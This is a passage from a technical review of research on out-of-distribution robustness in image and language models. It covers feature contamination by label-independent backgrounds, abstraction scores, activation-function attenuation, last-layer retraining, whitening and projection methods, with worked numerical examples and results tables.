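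Three models are weak evidence, however, because two unrelated measures would rank them in the same order one time in six. The domain was also easy to read from all three, with error rates equivalent to about 1, 4 and 20 mistakes on 2,000 pictures. And the CLIP models differ from the ResNet-50 in their training data and objective, so the linearity of their features may not be what made them more robust. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings and paintings comes from having similar pictures in its training data.

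Style is relevant to CLIP's training, because captions often mention that a picture is a sketch or a cartoon. Kempf and colleagues found that captions naming the style separated doodles from other pictures in their models. CLIP may therefore make the domain readable because knowing the style helps match pictures with captions. If so, we can learn little from CLIP about features that are irrelevant throughout pre-training.

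A more basic problem is that the domain probe measures linear decodability, which contamination can leave intact. In the contaminated two-neuron network from earlier, the two outputs add up to 0.8 for the weak background and 1 for the strong one, so a linear probe can identify the background perfectly, but the background's abstraction score, which compares its direction for the two animals, is 0. A better test on PACS would be whether changing a photograph to a sketch shifts the representation in the same direction for dogs as for horses.

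The other evidence for the conjecture is that CLIP's neurons fire more densely than those of its distilled student, but this could also mean that CLIP represents more features.

### More combinations and lost features

In their 2025 paper on data scaling, Uselis and colleagues varied the number of training images and their diversity separately, and found that diversity mattered more for compositional generalization. Training on a larger share of the possible combinations led networks to learn additive representations.

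Diverse training data may make features more linear because memorizing each combination of concepts becomes less practical as the number of combinations grows. If a dataset has 15 animals and 20 cameras, and each animal appears at only one camera, a network can learn 15 separate patterns, however many pictures it receives. If the same number of pictures covers all 300 pairs, the network would need 300 separate patterns, while an additive code needs only 35 vectors, one for each animal and one for each camera. This argument applies to combinations of familiar values, and it does not show that diversity makes background features more linear when they are unrelated to the task.

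Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) are less optimistic about broad pre-training. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, they argue that once a network has encoded a feature, it tends not to learn similar new ones. Which features it keeps may depend on chance factors such as the order of the training data.

Their example has two features, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. Positive points lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and negative points at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. No straight line separates the two classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point. If that point is $(-1, 0)$, the classifier can label a point positive whenever $\varphi_1 > 0.5$, without using $\varphi_2$. A network that keeps only the features its classifier uses will then lose $\varphi_2$.

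Suppose a new task contains both positive points and only the negative point at $(0, 1)$, with the two classes equally common. A probe on $\varphi_2$ solves it perfectly. On $\varphi_1$, the negative examples lie at 0, between positive examples at −1 and 1, so no single threshold can be right more than 75 percent of the time. A linear probe on the representation can no longer solve the task, even though the original training data included all three points. The example rests on the assumption, not derived from SGD, that training discards the unused feature.

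Yang, Zhang and Bottou looked for lost features in real networks by training several ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starting points and concatenating their representations. They kept the total training roughly constant, so each network in a larger group trained for less time. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes trained on each dataset.

| Networks joined | Total training steps | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 |
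|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 400,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 400,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 400,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Joining networks made almost no difference on ImageNet but helped considerably on the other datasets. This suggests that the networks had learned different features that were interchangeable for the original task. A probe on five networks also has five times as many coordinates, which may explain some of the gain, but size is probably not the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bottou, four joined networks reached 46.6 percent on iNaturalist, compared with 37.3 percent for a single wider network with as many parameters.

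Losing features is compatible with both contamination and the linearization conjecture. The lost features are useful but largely duplicate information that the network already has, whereas contamination involves features that carry no information about the label. A network could therefore accumulate irrelevant features while discarding some useful ones, and pre-training could linearize the remaining features without recovering the lost ones.

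### How training aligns a concept's directions

Yang, Saxe and Latham provide a more exact account of how linear features develop. Their theory follows the abstraction score $\alpha$ during training for two concepts, shape $s$ and color $c$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The average representation of each combination is the sum of a constant, a shape term, a color term and a term for the product $sc$. They assume that these terms are orthogonal. If $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_{SC}$ are the strengths of the shape and product terms, then

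$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lambda_{SC}}{\lambda_S}.$$

In the earlier example $h = (s, c, b\,s\,c)$, $\nu$ is $b^2$. The inputs and the training targets have ratios of their own, $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the score eventually settles at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

One simulation uses $\nu_x = 0.39$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, which correspond to alignment scores of 0.44 for the inputs and 0.85 for the targets. The network's final score is 0.70, between the two. If the targets are separate labels for shape and color, $\nu_y$ is 0 and the final score is 1, regardless of the inputs. Next-word prediction has noisier targets, so perfect alignment is less likely.

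The square root comes from the way each term grows. If $\lambda$ is a term's strength in the representation, and $\lambda^x$ and $\lambda^y$ are its strengths in the inputs and targets, then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,\lambda^x\lambda^y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is larger when the penalty on the readout's weights is weaker. This equation assumes that the readout adapts to the representation instantly. While $\lambda$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda^x\lambda^y$. Once $\lambda$ is large, its square grows at a steady rate proportional to $\lambda^x\lambda^y$, so $\lambda$ itself grows in proportion to the square root of that product.

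These two phases explain why the scale of the initial weights matters. If the weights start very small, the exponential phase is long. If $\nu_x\nu_y$ is also below 1, the shape term gets far ahead of the product term, and $\alpha$ comes close to 1. Later the shape term slows down, the product term catches up, and $\alpha$ falls to its final value. The time $\alpha$ spends near 1 grows logarithmically as the initial weights shrink. Very large initial weights skip the exponential phase, so $\alpha$ never rises much above its final value. A network with small initial weights can therefore have better-aligned features partway through training than at the end.

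Depth brings the final score closer to that of the targets. With $L$ hidden layers that grow at equal rates, the ratio in the last of them settles at

$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\;\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

For the inputs and targets above, the final score is 0.70 with one hidden layer, 0.80 with four and 0.83 with nine, and it approaches 0.85 as more layers are added. Depth raises the score only if the targets have a higher score than the inputs. In that case, the score also rises from layer to layer within the network.

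Small ResNets trained on red and blue cubes and spheres from 3DShapes showed the same trends. Smaller initial weights gave a higher peak score, deeper networks had higher final scores, and the score rose from layer to layer. The theory's qualitative predictions seem fairly robust, since these networks have ReLUs and break several of its assumptions.

If color is absent from the targets, its $\lambda^y$ in the growth equation is zero, so the color term does not grow. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that linear networks do not accumulate label-independent features.

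### What nonlinear activation functions change

Yang, Saxe and Latham analyze nonlinear networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, comparing ReLU with the error function (erf), an S-shaped function similar to tanh. With erf, the final score of the pre-activations is close to that of a linear network when erf is nearly linear over the relevant range and the readout penalty is weak.

With ReLU, the final score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Given perfectly clean targets, a linear network always reaches a score of 1, but a ReLU network does so only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1. At $\nu_x = 2.7$, where the inputs have a score of −0.46, the predicted final score is about 0.2, and it approaches −1 as $\nu_x$ increases further. Clean targets may therefore not be enough to align a ReLU network's features if the inputs are badly misaligned. This part of the theory assumes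 that shape and color are equally strong in the targets, so it does not cover tasks where color is irrelevant.

Their attenuation law concerns what happens to the score between a layer's pre-activations and its activations. They prove that, at any moment in training,

$$\alpha_{\text{activations}} = A\,\alpha_{\text{pre-activations}}, \qquad 0 \le A \le 1,$$

for erf, ReLU and leaky ReLU. These functions therefore cannot improve a positive abstraction score, and they generally lower it. The proof assumes the same symmetry between combinations as the linear theory, and an infinitely wide layer with Gaussian pre-activations.

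In such a layer, the similarity between the activations for two pictures depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between their pre-activations. For all three functions, that similarity is a power series in $\rho$ with no negative coefficients after the constant term. The constant cancels out of the score, and the linear term alone would leave the score unchanged. Yang, Saxe and Latham show that no higher power of $\rho$ gives a score larger in absolute value, so the full series cannot either.

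The shape-and-color square shows how much a single layer can matter. With one item per combination, let $r_s$ be the similarity between items that share only their shape, $r_c$ between those that share only their color, and $r_0$ between those that share neither. If an item's similarity to itself is 1, the score is

$$\alpha = \frac{r_s - r_0}{1-r_c}.$$

For the centered square $(s, c)$ and random weights, the pre-activations have $r_s = r_c = 0$ and $r_0 = -1$, which gives a score of 1. ReLU changes these similarities to $1/\pi$, $1/\pi$ and 0, so the score falls to 0.47. Erf leaves them at 0, 0 and −1, so the score stays at 1.

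The difference arises because ReLU contains an absolute value: $\text{ReLU}(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$. The absolute value is the same at opposite corners of the square, as is the product $sc$, so ReLU can introduce a product term. Erf changes sign with its input, so it can introduce a product term only when the square is off-center.

Something similar happens in the contaminated two-neuron network, although it is far too small for the theorem to apply. Strengthening the background adds the same vector to the pre-activations for coyotes and bobcats, so the background's abstraction score is 1 before ReLU, but it falls to 0 after ReLU. A network can therefore have a high score before the activation function and still be contaminated.

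### Tests on DINOv3 and Gemma 4

If activation functions weaken alignment, removing one from a trained network should strengthen the alignment. Yang, Saxe and Latham tested this in two transformers that use GELU. They replaced GELU with the identity function at one layer at a time, leaving the weights unchanged, then reran the network and measured the representation immediately after that layer.

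The first test used 4,000 pictures of colored shapes and DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with 24 layers. The abstraction score for shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In the unmodified network, the score also tended to rise with depth, as the linear theory predicts when the targets are better aligned than the inputs. The paper shows these results as curves and does not report the average gain.

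The second test used Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, and 18 pairs of languages. For each of 80 translations per pair, such as "water" and "agua", the researchers calculated how the representation changed from one language to the other. They scored each pair by the average cosine similarity between those changes. Removing the nonlinearity from the last layer raised the average score from 0.207 to 0.242, and the score rose for all 18 pairs.

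They also trained probes to identify the language from 40 translations and tested them on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4 to 95.3 percent. It rose or stayed the same for 17 of the 18 language pairs and fell from 85.0 to 83.8 percent for French and Spanish. Each test set has 80 words, so the average gain is less than one more correctly classified word per language pair.

The direction of these results supports the attenuation law, but the effect on probes is small. A score of 0.242 is still far from perfect alignment, and the probes were tested on new words in familiar languages, not on a new language or text format. The test is also indirect. A transformer adds each layer's output to the representation it received, so the measured vectors contain much more than the activations that the theorem describes. The experiment also does not show that training a network with fewer nonlinearities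 would make it more robust.

### Swapping backgrounds

Other changes to training are meant to reduce reliance on irrelevant features without necessarily making the features linear. Roder and Schweighofer paste objects onto random backgrounds, using a small network trained to separate each object from its surroundings. On Waterbirds, they needed only 287 pictures, roughly labeled to show which patches contained the bird, to train this network. An image generator then fills the hole left by each bird.

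Background swapping helped most when the training set contained no mismatched birds. Accuracy on the worst group was then 33.4 percent with ordinary training, 79.1 percent with the best competing method, and 92.2 percent with background swapping. The quality of the filling mattered little, since using a picture's average color instead of the image generator lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

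All of these tests, including those on dogs and vehicles, use backgrounds that are spuriously correlated with the label, not ones already independent of it. Random swapping makes the background roughly independent of the label. Zhang and colleagues prove that contamination occurs under this condition, so swapping would not stop it in their data model.

Swapping creates new combinations of animals and backgrounds, which is mostly what the tests involve. It does not widen the range of backgrounds, because the new ones also come from the training set. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from other sources might protect against a shift to snow, but this experiment did not test that.

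### Large learning rates

A simpler change is to increase the learning rate, the size of each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on several datasets with a built-in shortcut in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In Colored MNIST, for example, a digit's color matches its label in 97.5 percent of training examples. Networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate when the color no longer predicted the digit, unless the rate was so large that training broke down. Larger learning rates similarly helped a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on photographs of faces.

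Barsbey and colleagues argue that the network learns the shortcut first and that large steps quickly make its outputs more extreme. If the shortcut gives every example a margin of size $m$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for examples that follow it and $\log(1 + e^m)$ for exceptions. If 2.5 percent of examples are exceptions, they account for about 10 percent of the total loss at $m = 1$ and 95 percent at $m = 5$. Confident mistakes therefore produce strong updates against the shortcut. They found that test accuracy was closely related to the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training.

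This mechanism depends on examples where a shortcut fails. A feature that is independent of the label cannot serve as a shortcut, so there is no obvious reason for a large learning rate to suppress it in the same way. In the contamination theorem, the learning rate is very small, and changing it mainly changes how many steps the background weights take to grow.

The experiments provide only limited evidence about label-independent features. One synthetic dataset includes noise inputs, and Barsbey and colleagues plot the influence of these inputs on predictions during training, but they do not test what happens when the noise moves outside its training range. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, larger learning rates made networks rely less on image backgrounds, but those backgrounds may be partly correlated with the labels.

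Larger learning rates also led to sparser activations, so fewer neurons fired for each picture. Zhang and colleagues treat CLIP's denser activations as a sign of better-separated features. Since robustness accompanied sparser activations in one case and denser ones in the other, the number of active neurons does not reliably indicate contamination.

### Restricting updates to core features

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a remedy aimed directly at contamination. An ordinary update adds a multiple of the whole picture $x$ to a neuron's weights. If $P$ is the projection onto the space spanned by the core features, the restricted update is

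$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\alpha\,P x,$$

where $\alpha$ is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation, not the abstraction score. In the earlier example with one core and one background feature, a coyote's update changes from a multiple of $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the same multiple of $(0.5, 0)$. The background weight then cannot grow, even if the neuron fires only for coyotes.

Zhang and colleagues did not test this remedy on label-independent or spurious features. They cite Idnani and colleagues, who improved OOD generalization by projecting a network's intermediate representations onto certain subspaces, but this method restricts the representations rather than the updates. They say that how to find the right subspace without already knowing the core features is an open problem.

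In their own data model, labels are enough to find one suitable direction. Subtracting the average input of one class from that of the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y = -1] = 2\sum_{j \in \text{core}} \mu_j m_j .$$

Subtracting one class's average input from the other's cancels the background, because its average is the same in both classes. Every input's projection onto the remaining direction has the same sign as its label, so updates restricted to that direction could solve the task without contamination. However, a background correlated with the label would not cancel, and the restriction would then preserve the shortcut. With real images, the average coyote minus the average bobcat is a blur that shows little of the shape of their ears. The restriction would probably have to apply in later layers, where the core directions change during training.

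## Changing the readout or the features of a trained network

Restricting updates to core features would require training the network again. Replacing only the trained network's readout, or transforming its features before they reach the readout, takes much less compute. Neither change can recover information that the representation has lost. Researchers developed most of these methods to address spurious correlations, so success on the usual benchmarks is only indirect evidence of how well they address contamination.

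### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that a network misled by backgrounds has often learned the core features too, but its readout gives the background too much weight. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested the networks on birds in scenery and on the same birds against plain gray. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

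| Background matches bird in training | Birds in scenery | Birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds recognized birds well when the background was removed. These networks started from ImageNet weights, which probably supplied many of the bird features, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

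Deep feature reweighting (DFR) discards the trained readout and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common, so the background no longer predicts the label. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights lets the readout drop unnecessary features. The table compares DFR's worst-group accuracy with that of Group DRO, which gives more weight to the worst-performing groups throughout training.

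| Dataset | Label / spurious feature | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird / background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Hair color / gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences / negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity / mentions of identity | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO while using group labels only for the held-out set. On Waterbirds, average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent. This drop is expected because the background helps with the common groups.

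Training a new readout fails when the network has not learned the core feature well. In one dataset, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training example, a new readout could not identify the vehicle accurately, but it could when the digit matched in 99 percent of examples.

Retraining only the readout also changes a network less than retraining the whole network does. When shape and texture conflicted, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4 percent of cases. Retraining its readout on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0 percent, but training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4 percent.

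One experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues comes closer to the shift that matters for contamination. They fitted a readout to photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds and tested it on objects in front of paintings. Accuracy improved, even though the readout had not been trained on painted backgrounds. However, backgrounds in the original photographs were correlated with the objects, so the gain may have come from removing that correlation.

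### Why retraining helps

Later work found that, surprisingly, retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) reported experiments that did not support their initial hypothesis that gradient descent was finding a more robust max-margin readout. The readout approached the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and the smallest margin did not correlate well with group accuracy.

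Better group balance explained the results. When Hill and colleagues gave the held-out set the same group balance as the training set, retraining brought no improvement over ordinary training. Some methods that appear to work without balancing groups do so indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives a held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\, e^{-\gamma \hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original network gives the correct class, $\gamma$ is a setting and $\beta_y$ compensates for class size. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ counts 30 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.95$. Most badly misclassified examples come from rare groups, so the weighting makes those groups count for more.

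### Neurons that mix core and spurious features

Reweighting works best if core and spurious features are represented by different neurons. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined individual neurons in a network that classifies skin lesions. Almost half of the benign training images showed a colored patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did.

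| Test pictures | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR greatly improved detection of malignant lesions but misclassified many more benign lesions that had no patches. Overall test accuracy fell from 90.1 to 87.4 percent.

After retraining, a patch made both classes easier to recognize. If it had only pushed the score toward "benign", it would have made malignant pictures harder to recognize. The researchers had to paste patches onto the malignant pictures by computer, including those used to train the new readout. The readout may therefore have replaced the old shortcut with a new one by learning to tell pasted patches from real ones.

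DFR set 96 percent of the readout weights to zero on this dataset and 65 percent on Waterbirds. Some of the discarded neurons responded mainly to patches, and some of the retained ones responded only to lesions. Other retained neurons responded to the patch in images that had one and to the lesion in images that did not. Le and colleagues show examples of these mixed neurons but do not count them. Because the patch was correlated with the label, these neurons are not evidence that label-independent features build up, but they present the same difficulty for a readout.

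In convolutional networks, some of this mixing may occur just before the readout. The last feature map has separate values for different places in the image, and average pooling reduces each channel to its mean. If a channel is 0.8 at the bird's position and 0.4 at each of nine background positions, its mean is 0.44, and the background contributes 0.36 of that.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) measures how much the pooled features change when either the core or the spurious part of an image is replaced. It finds that channels mix core and spurious information, while positions in the feature map keep them separate until pooling. It proposes replacing uniform average pooling with attention, which can give some positions more weight than others. This change acts one step earlier than DFR, when the two kinds of information are better separated.

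### Whitening the features before a probe

A probe can also favor a spurious feature simply because that feature varies a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this preference to the max-margin objective. If $x_i$ is the centered representation of example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, $+1$ or $-1$, the max-margin probe solves

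$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Rotate the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of coordinate $k$. That coordinate's contribution to the score has a standard deviation of $|v_k|$, where $v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\, w_k$. The quantity that the probe minimizes is therefore

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

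A coordinate with a small variance needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the score, so its penalty is larger. With $v_k = 1$, the penalty is 1 for a variance of 1 and 0.04 for a variance of 25. If the ground's color varies much more than the animal's shape, the probe relies more on the ground's color wherever both fit the training labels. A penalty on squared weights has the same effect in logistic regression.

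Whitening divides each rotated coordinate by its standard deviation, so every $\lambda_k$ becomes 1 and the penalty becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$. It preserves linear decodability but changes which of several accurate probes training finds. On whitened data, the max-margin probe also minimizes the sum of squared margins, subject to every margin being at least 1. If some weights give every training example a margin of exactly 1, the max-margin probe has those weights.

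#### Estimating the variances

Whitening needs the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 coordinates. If those coordinates were independent noise with a variance of 1, the estimated variances along the rotated axes would range from about 0.12 to 2.7. Whitening would then stretch some noise directions almost five times as much as others by chance. As the number of coordinates approaches the number of examples, the smallest estimates approach zero, and a probe can use the inflated noise to memorize examples.

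Holstege and colleagues therefore use an estimator that keeps the directions found in the data but adjusts each estimated variance separately. In their simulations, whitening without this adjustment did poorly when there were about as many noise coordinates as examples. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the adjustment gave a small average gain that was not statistically significant.

#### Results and limits

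The simulated data had one core feature, one spurious feature with five times the core feature's scale, and a varying number of noise coordinates. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90 percent of 1,000 training examples and 50 percent of test examples. Without whitening, test accuracy fell as noise coordinates were added, since the probe could rely on the spurious feature and use noise to fit the exceptions. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. With more, accuracy was lower but still well above that of the unwhitened probe.

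Holstege and colleagues also prove what weights the whitened probe approaches when noise coordinates outnumber examples and both numbers grow. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between label and spurious attribute, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance within each of the two features before scaling. If $\zeta = 1 + \sigma^2$, the core and spurious features contribute to the score in proportion to

$$\frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}.$$

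For the simulation's values, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, these are 0.97 and 0.02. With $\sigma = 1$ they would be 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening removes the advantage of a large scale, but a probe still relies on a spurious feature when the core feature is noisy. If $\rho$ is zero, the second expression is zero, so a background that is independent of the label and has its own direction is not much of a problem for a linear probe to begin with.

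On real data, Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to networks fine-tuned on each benchmark. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with scaling each coordinate to unit variance without removing correlations. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, possibly because negation words are not a high-variance feature there. Combining whitening with DFR or automatic feature reweighting improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets.

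Whitening is an attractive default because it needs no labels for the background, but it relies on the high-variance features being the spurious ones. If the core feature has the largest variance, whitening removes a helpful bias toward it.

### Projecting and splitting the representation

Another approach removes part of the representation before later layers or the readout can use it. *Don't forget the nullspace!* (Idnani, Madan and colleagues, 2023) found that images from a new domain can fall partly in the nullspace of the features learned in training, the directions those features do not respond to. This happened in networks trained on several datasets, including camera-trap images. Projecting intermediate representations onto the span of the directions that give the highest training accuracy consistently improved OOD performance.

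Projection helps if the new background mostly adds variation in directions that training never used. In a contaminated neuron, however, the background changes an output that is essential for training accuracy. A projection chosen by training accuracy would keep that neuron, along with the background's effect on it.

Removing the background completely may not be desirable either. In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested networks on objects in front of mismatched backgrounds, and on blurred or otherwise corrupted objects in front of their usual ones. They trained 170 networks on each of two datasets, one with objects pasted onto plain colors and the other with objects pasted onto scenes. Networks that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88 on the two datasets. Methods designed to ignore the background improved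 results on mismatched backgrounds but worsened them on corrupted objects.

They propose encoding the object and the background in orthogonal subspaces and giving the background a small weight. If $P$ projects onto the object subspace, one way to write such a reweighting is

$$h' = P h + a\,(I - P)h, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

Suppose a clear keyboard adds 2 to the score for "keyboard" and a blurred one subtracts 0.2, while an office background adds $3a$ and a beach subtracts $3a$. With $a = 1$, a clear keyboard on a beach scores −1. With $a = 0$, a blurred keyboard in an office scores −0.2. With $a = 0.2$, the two images score 1.4 and 0.4, so both are classified correctly.

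Ying, Hase and Bansal found that separate subspaces and suitable weights correlated with better results on both tests across their networks. They also manipulated the representations directly and report that both properties had a causal effect on performance, which is stronger evidence than the correlations found in pretrained encoders. To encourage these properties in new networks, they trained on objects with random backgrounds and on backgrounds alone. This improved one kind of generalization without hurting the other, but it requires masks that separate object from background.

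The mismatched test used familiar backgrounds in new pairings, so it did not test contamination. An orthogonal split is also impossible in the contaminated two-neuron network described earlier, because the directions in which the background moves the activations for coyotes and for bobcats together span the whole plane, and removing them would leave no direction to represent the animal.

### Fine-tuning after training the readout

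Fine-tuning changes the features as well as the readout, which can damage features that already generalize. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the readout first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

A small linear example shows why the training order matters. Suppose a pretrained encoder computes $h = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with both weights equal to 1, and the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The fine-tuning data contain only examples with $x_2 = 0$. If the readout weight $a$ starts at 0 and all the weights train together in very small steps, gradient descent keeps $a^2 - w_1^2$ at −1. Training stops when $a w_1 = 1$, with $a = 0.79$ and $w_1 = 1.27$. The encoder's weight on $x_2$ hasn't changed, so the network multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 instead of 1. If $a$ trains alone first, it reaches 1, and fine-tuning then has no error to correct.

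Zhang and colleagues point out that the existing theory of fine-tuning for OOD generalization covers two-layer linear networks. Contamination does not occur in their linear model, so the theory cannot be used to determine whether fine-tuning the readout first prevents it. Fine-tuning the readout first might limit new contamination, because examples that the readout already classifies with enough margin produce no hinge-loss gradient. But it would not remove background weights learned in pretraining.

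The last layer is not always the right one to retrain. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work by Lee and colleagues, which found that the best group of layers to retrain depends on the kind of shift.

### Can a linear readout undo contamination?

In the contamination theorem, the background is already independent of the label, so a balanced held-out set of familiar pictures has the same distribution as the training set. If Hill and colleagues are right about why last-layer retraining works, retraining on that set would correct little. A readout trained on pictures with the shifted background might do better, provided that the relevant neurons are still active.

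In the earlier two-neuron network, the bobcat neuron has 40 percent of the coyote neuron's background weight. The coyote neuron outputs $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(C + B)$ and the bobcat neuron outputs $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-C + 0.4B)$, with $C = 0.6$ for coyotes and $-0.6$ for bobcats. The original readout computes $h_1 - h_2$, and a new one computes $h_1 - 2.5h_2$. A positive score means "coyote".

| Background $B$ | Coyote $(h_1, h_2)$ | Bobcat $(h_1, h_2)$ | Original scores, coyote / bobcat | New scores, coyote / bobcat |
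|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3.6, 0.6) | (2.4, 1.8) | 3.0 / 0.6 | 2.1 / −2.1 |
| 0.4 (training) | (1.0, 0) | (0, 0.76) | 1.0 / −0.76 | 1.0 / −1.9 |
| −0.4 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.44) | 0.2 / −0.44 | 0.2 / −1.1 |
| −1.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

At $B = 3$, both neurons are active and the new readout cancels the background exactly, which corrects the misclassified bobcat. At $B = -0.4$, each animal activates only one neuron, so the readout can't separate $C$ from $B$, but multiplying its weights by five would restore the coyote's score to 1. At $B = -1.5$, both neurons are inactive for both animals, so no readout can distinguish them, and whitening or projecting the outputs first would not help.

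The weight of −2.5 is hard to find from familiar pictures. At $B = 0.4$, no picture activates both neurons, so we can't use these pictures to compare the neurons' background contributions. A max-margin probe trained on these pictures still misclassifies the bobcat at $B = 3$. Labeled pictures with strong backgrounds would provide the missing information.

Cancellation is also fragile when neurons contain similar mixtures. Suppose two coyote neurons compute $C + B$ and $C + 0.9B$. Subtracting nine times the first from ten times the second leaves exactly $C$ but multiplies independent noise in the neurons by about 13. This could be a serious problem in the contamination theorem's setting, where specialized neurons collect the background features in roughly the same proportions.

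#### Reading the layer before its activation function

The pre-activations still contain the information that disappears at $B = -1.5$. If $p_1 = C + B$ and $p_2 = -C + 0.4B$, then $p_1 - 2.5p_2 = 3.5C$ for every background, which is 2.1 for all coyotes and −2.1 for all bobcats.

Whitening has an advantage here. Suppose the familiar backgrounds have strengths of 0.2 and 0.4. An ordinary max-margin probe on the pre-activations only partly cancels the background, because the animal and background directions aren't orthogonal. A whitened probe cancels it exactly, because the weights that do so can give every training picture the same margin. Training the whitened probe doesn't require background labels or pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds.

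Reading the pre-activations would be less useful in a real network. A linear readout of first-layer pre-activations is just a linear classifier on the input, which is enough for the contamination theorem's data but not for recognizing animals in photographs. In a later layer, reading the pre-activations avoids the damage from that layer's activation function, but not from earlier ones. Still, the experiment would be easy to run on the distilled students. Zhang and colleagues fitted their probes to the students' final representations, so their results do not show how much of the teacher's OOD advantage could be recovered from earlier layers.

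### Finding the right directions without background labels

Zhang and colleagues left open how to find a suitable subspace without knowing which features are core. Several methods partly avoid the need for this knowledge by using other information about the data or assuming something about what spurious features look like.

NeuronTune, one of the methods that Holstege and colleagues combined with whitening, compares each coordinate's typical size on misclassified and correctly classified examples of the same class, and removes coordinates that are larger on the misclassified ones. It needs no background labels, but it can remove only whole coordinates, and it requires validation pictures on which the irrelevant feature causes errors. If the validation set contains only familiar backgrounds, NeuronTune may not detect a contaminated neuron.

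Project and Probe, a method by Chen, Lee and colleagues, first finds orthogonal directions in a frozen representation that predict the source labels, then uses a few examples from the target domain to learn how to combine them. It needs these examples instead of knowledge of the core features.

*Learning to Predict Zero* uses domain labels to learn a spurious subspace, then trains the encoder to put as little as possible into it. In tests where an added style matched the label with probability 0.99, the training made the style harder for a linear probe to detect while accuracy remained competitive. Because the method changes the encoder, it could in principle prevent neurons from mixing the features, which a new readout cannot do.

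| Method | Information about the irrelevant feature or new domain |
|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels for a held-out set |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Group labels for choosing its settings |
| Whitening | None |
| NeuronTune | None, but needs informative mistakes |
| Projection by training accuracy | None beyond the class labels |
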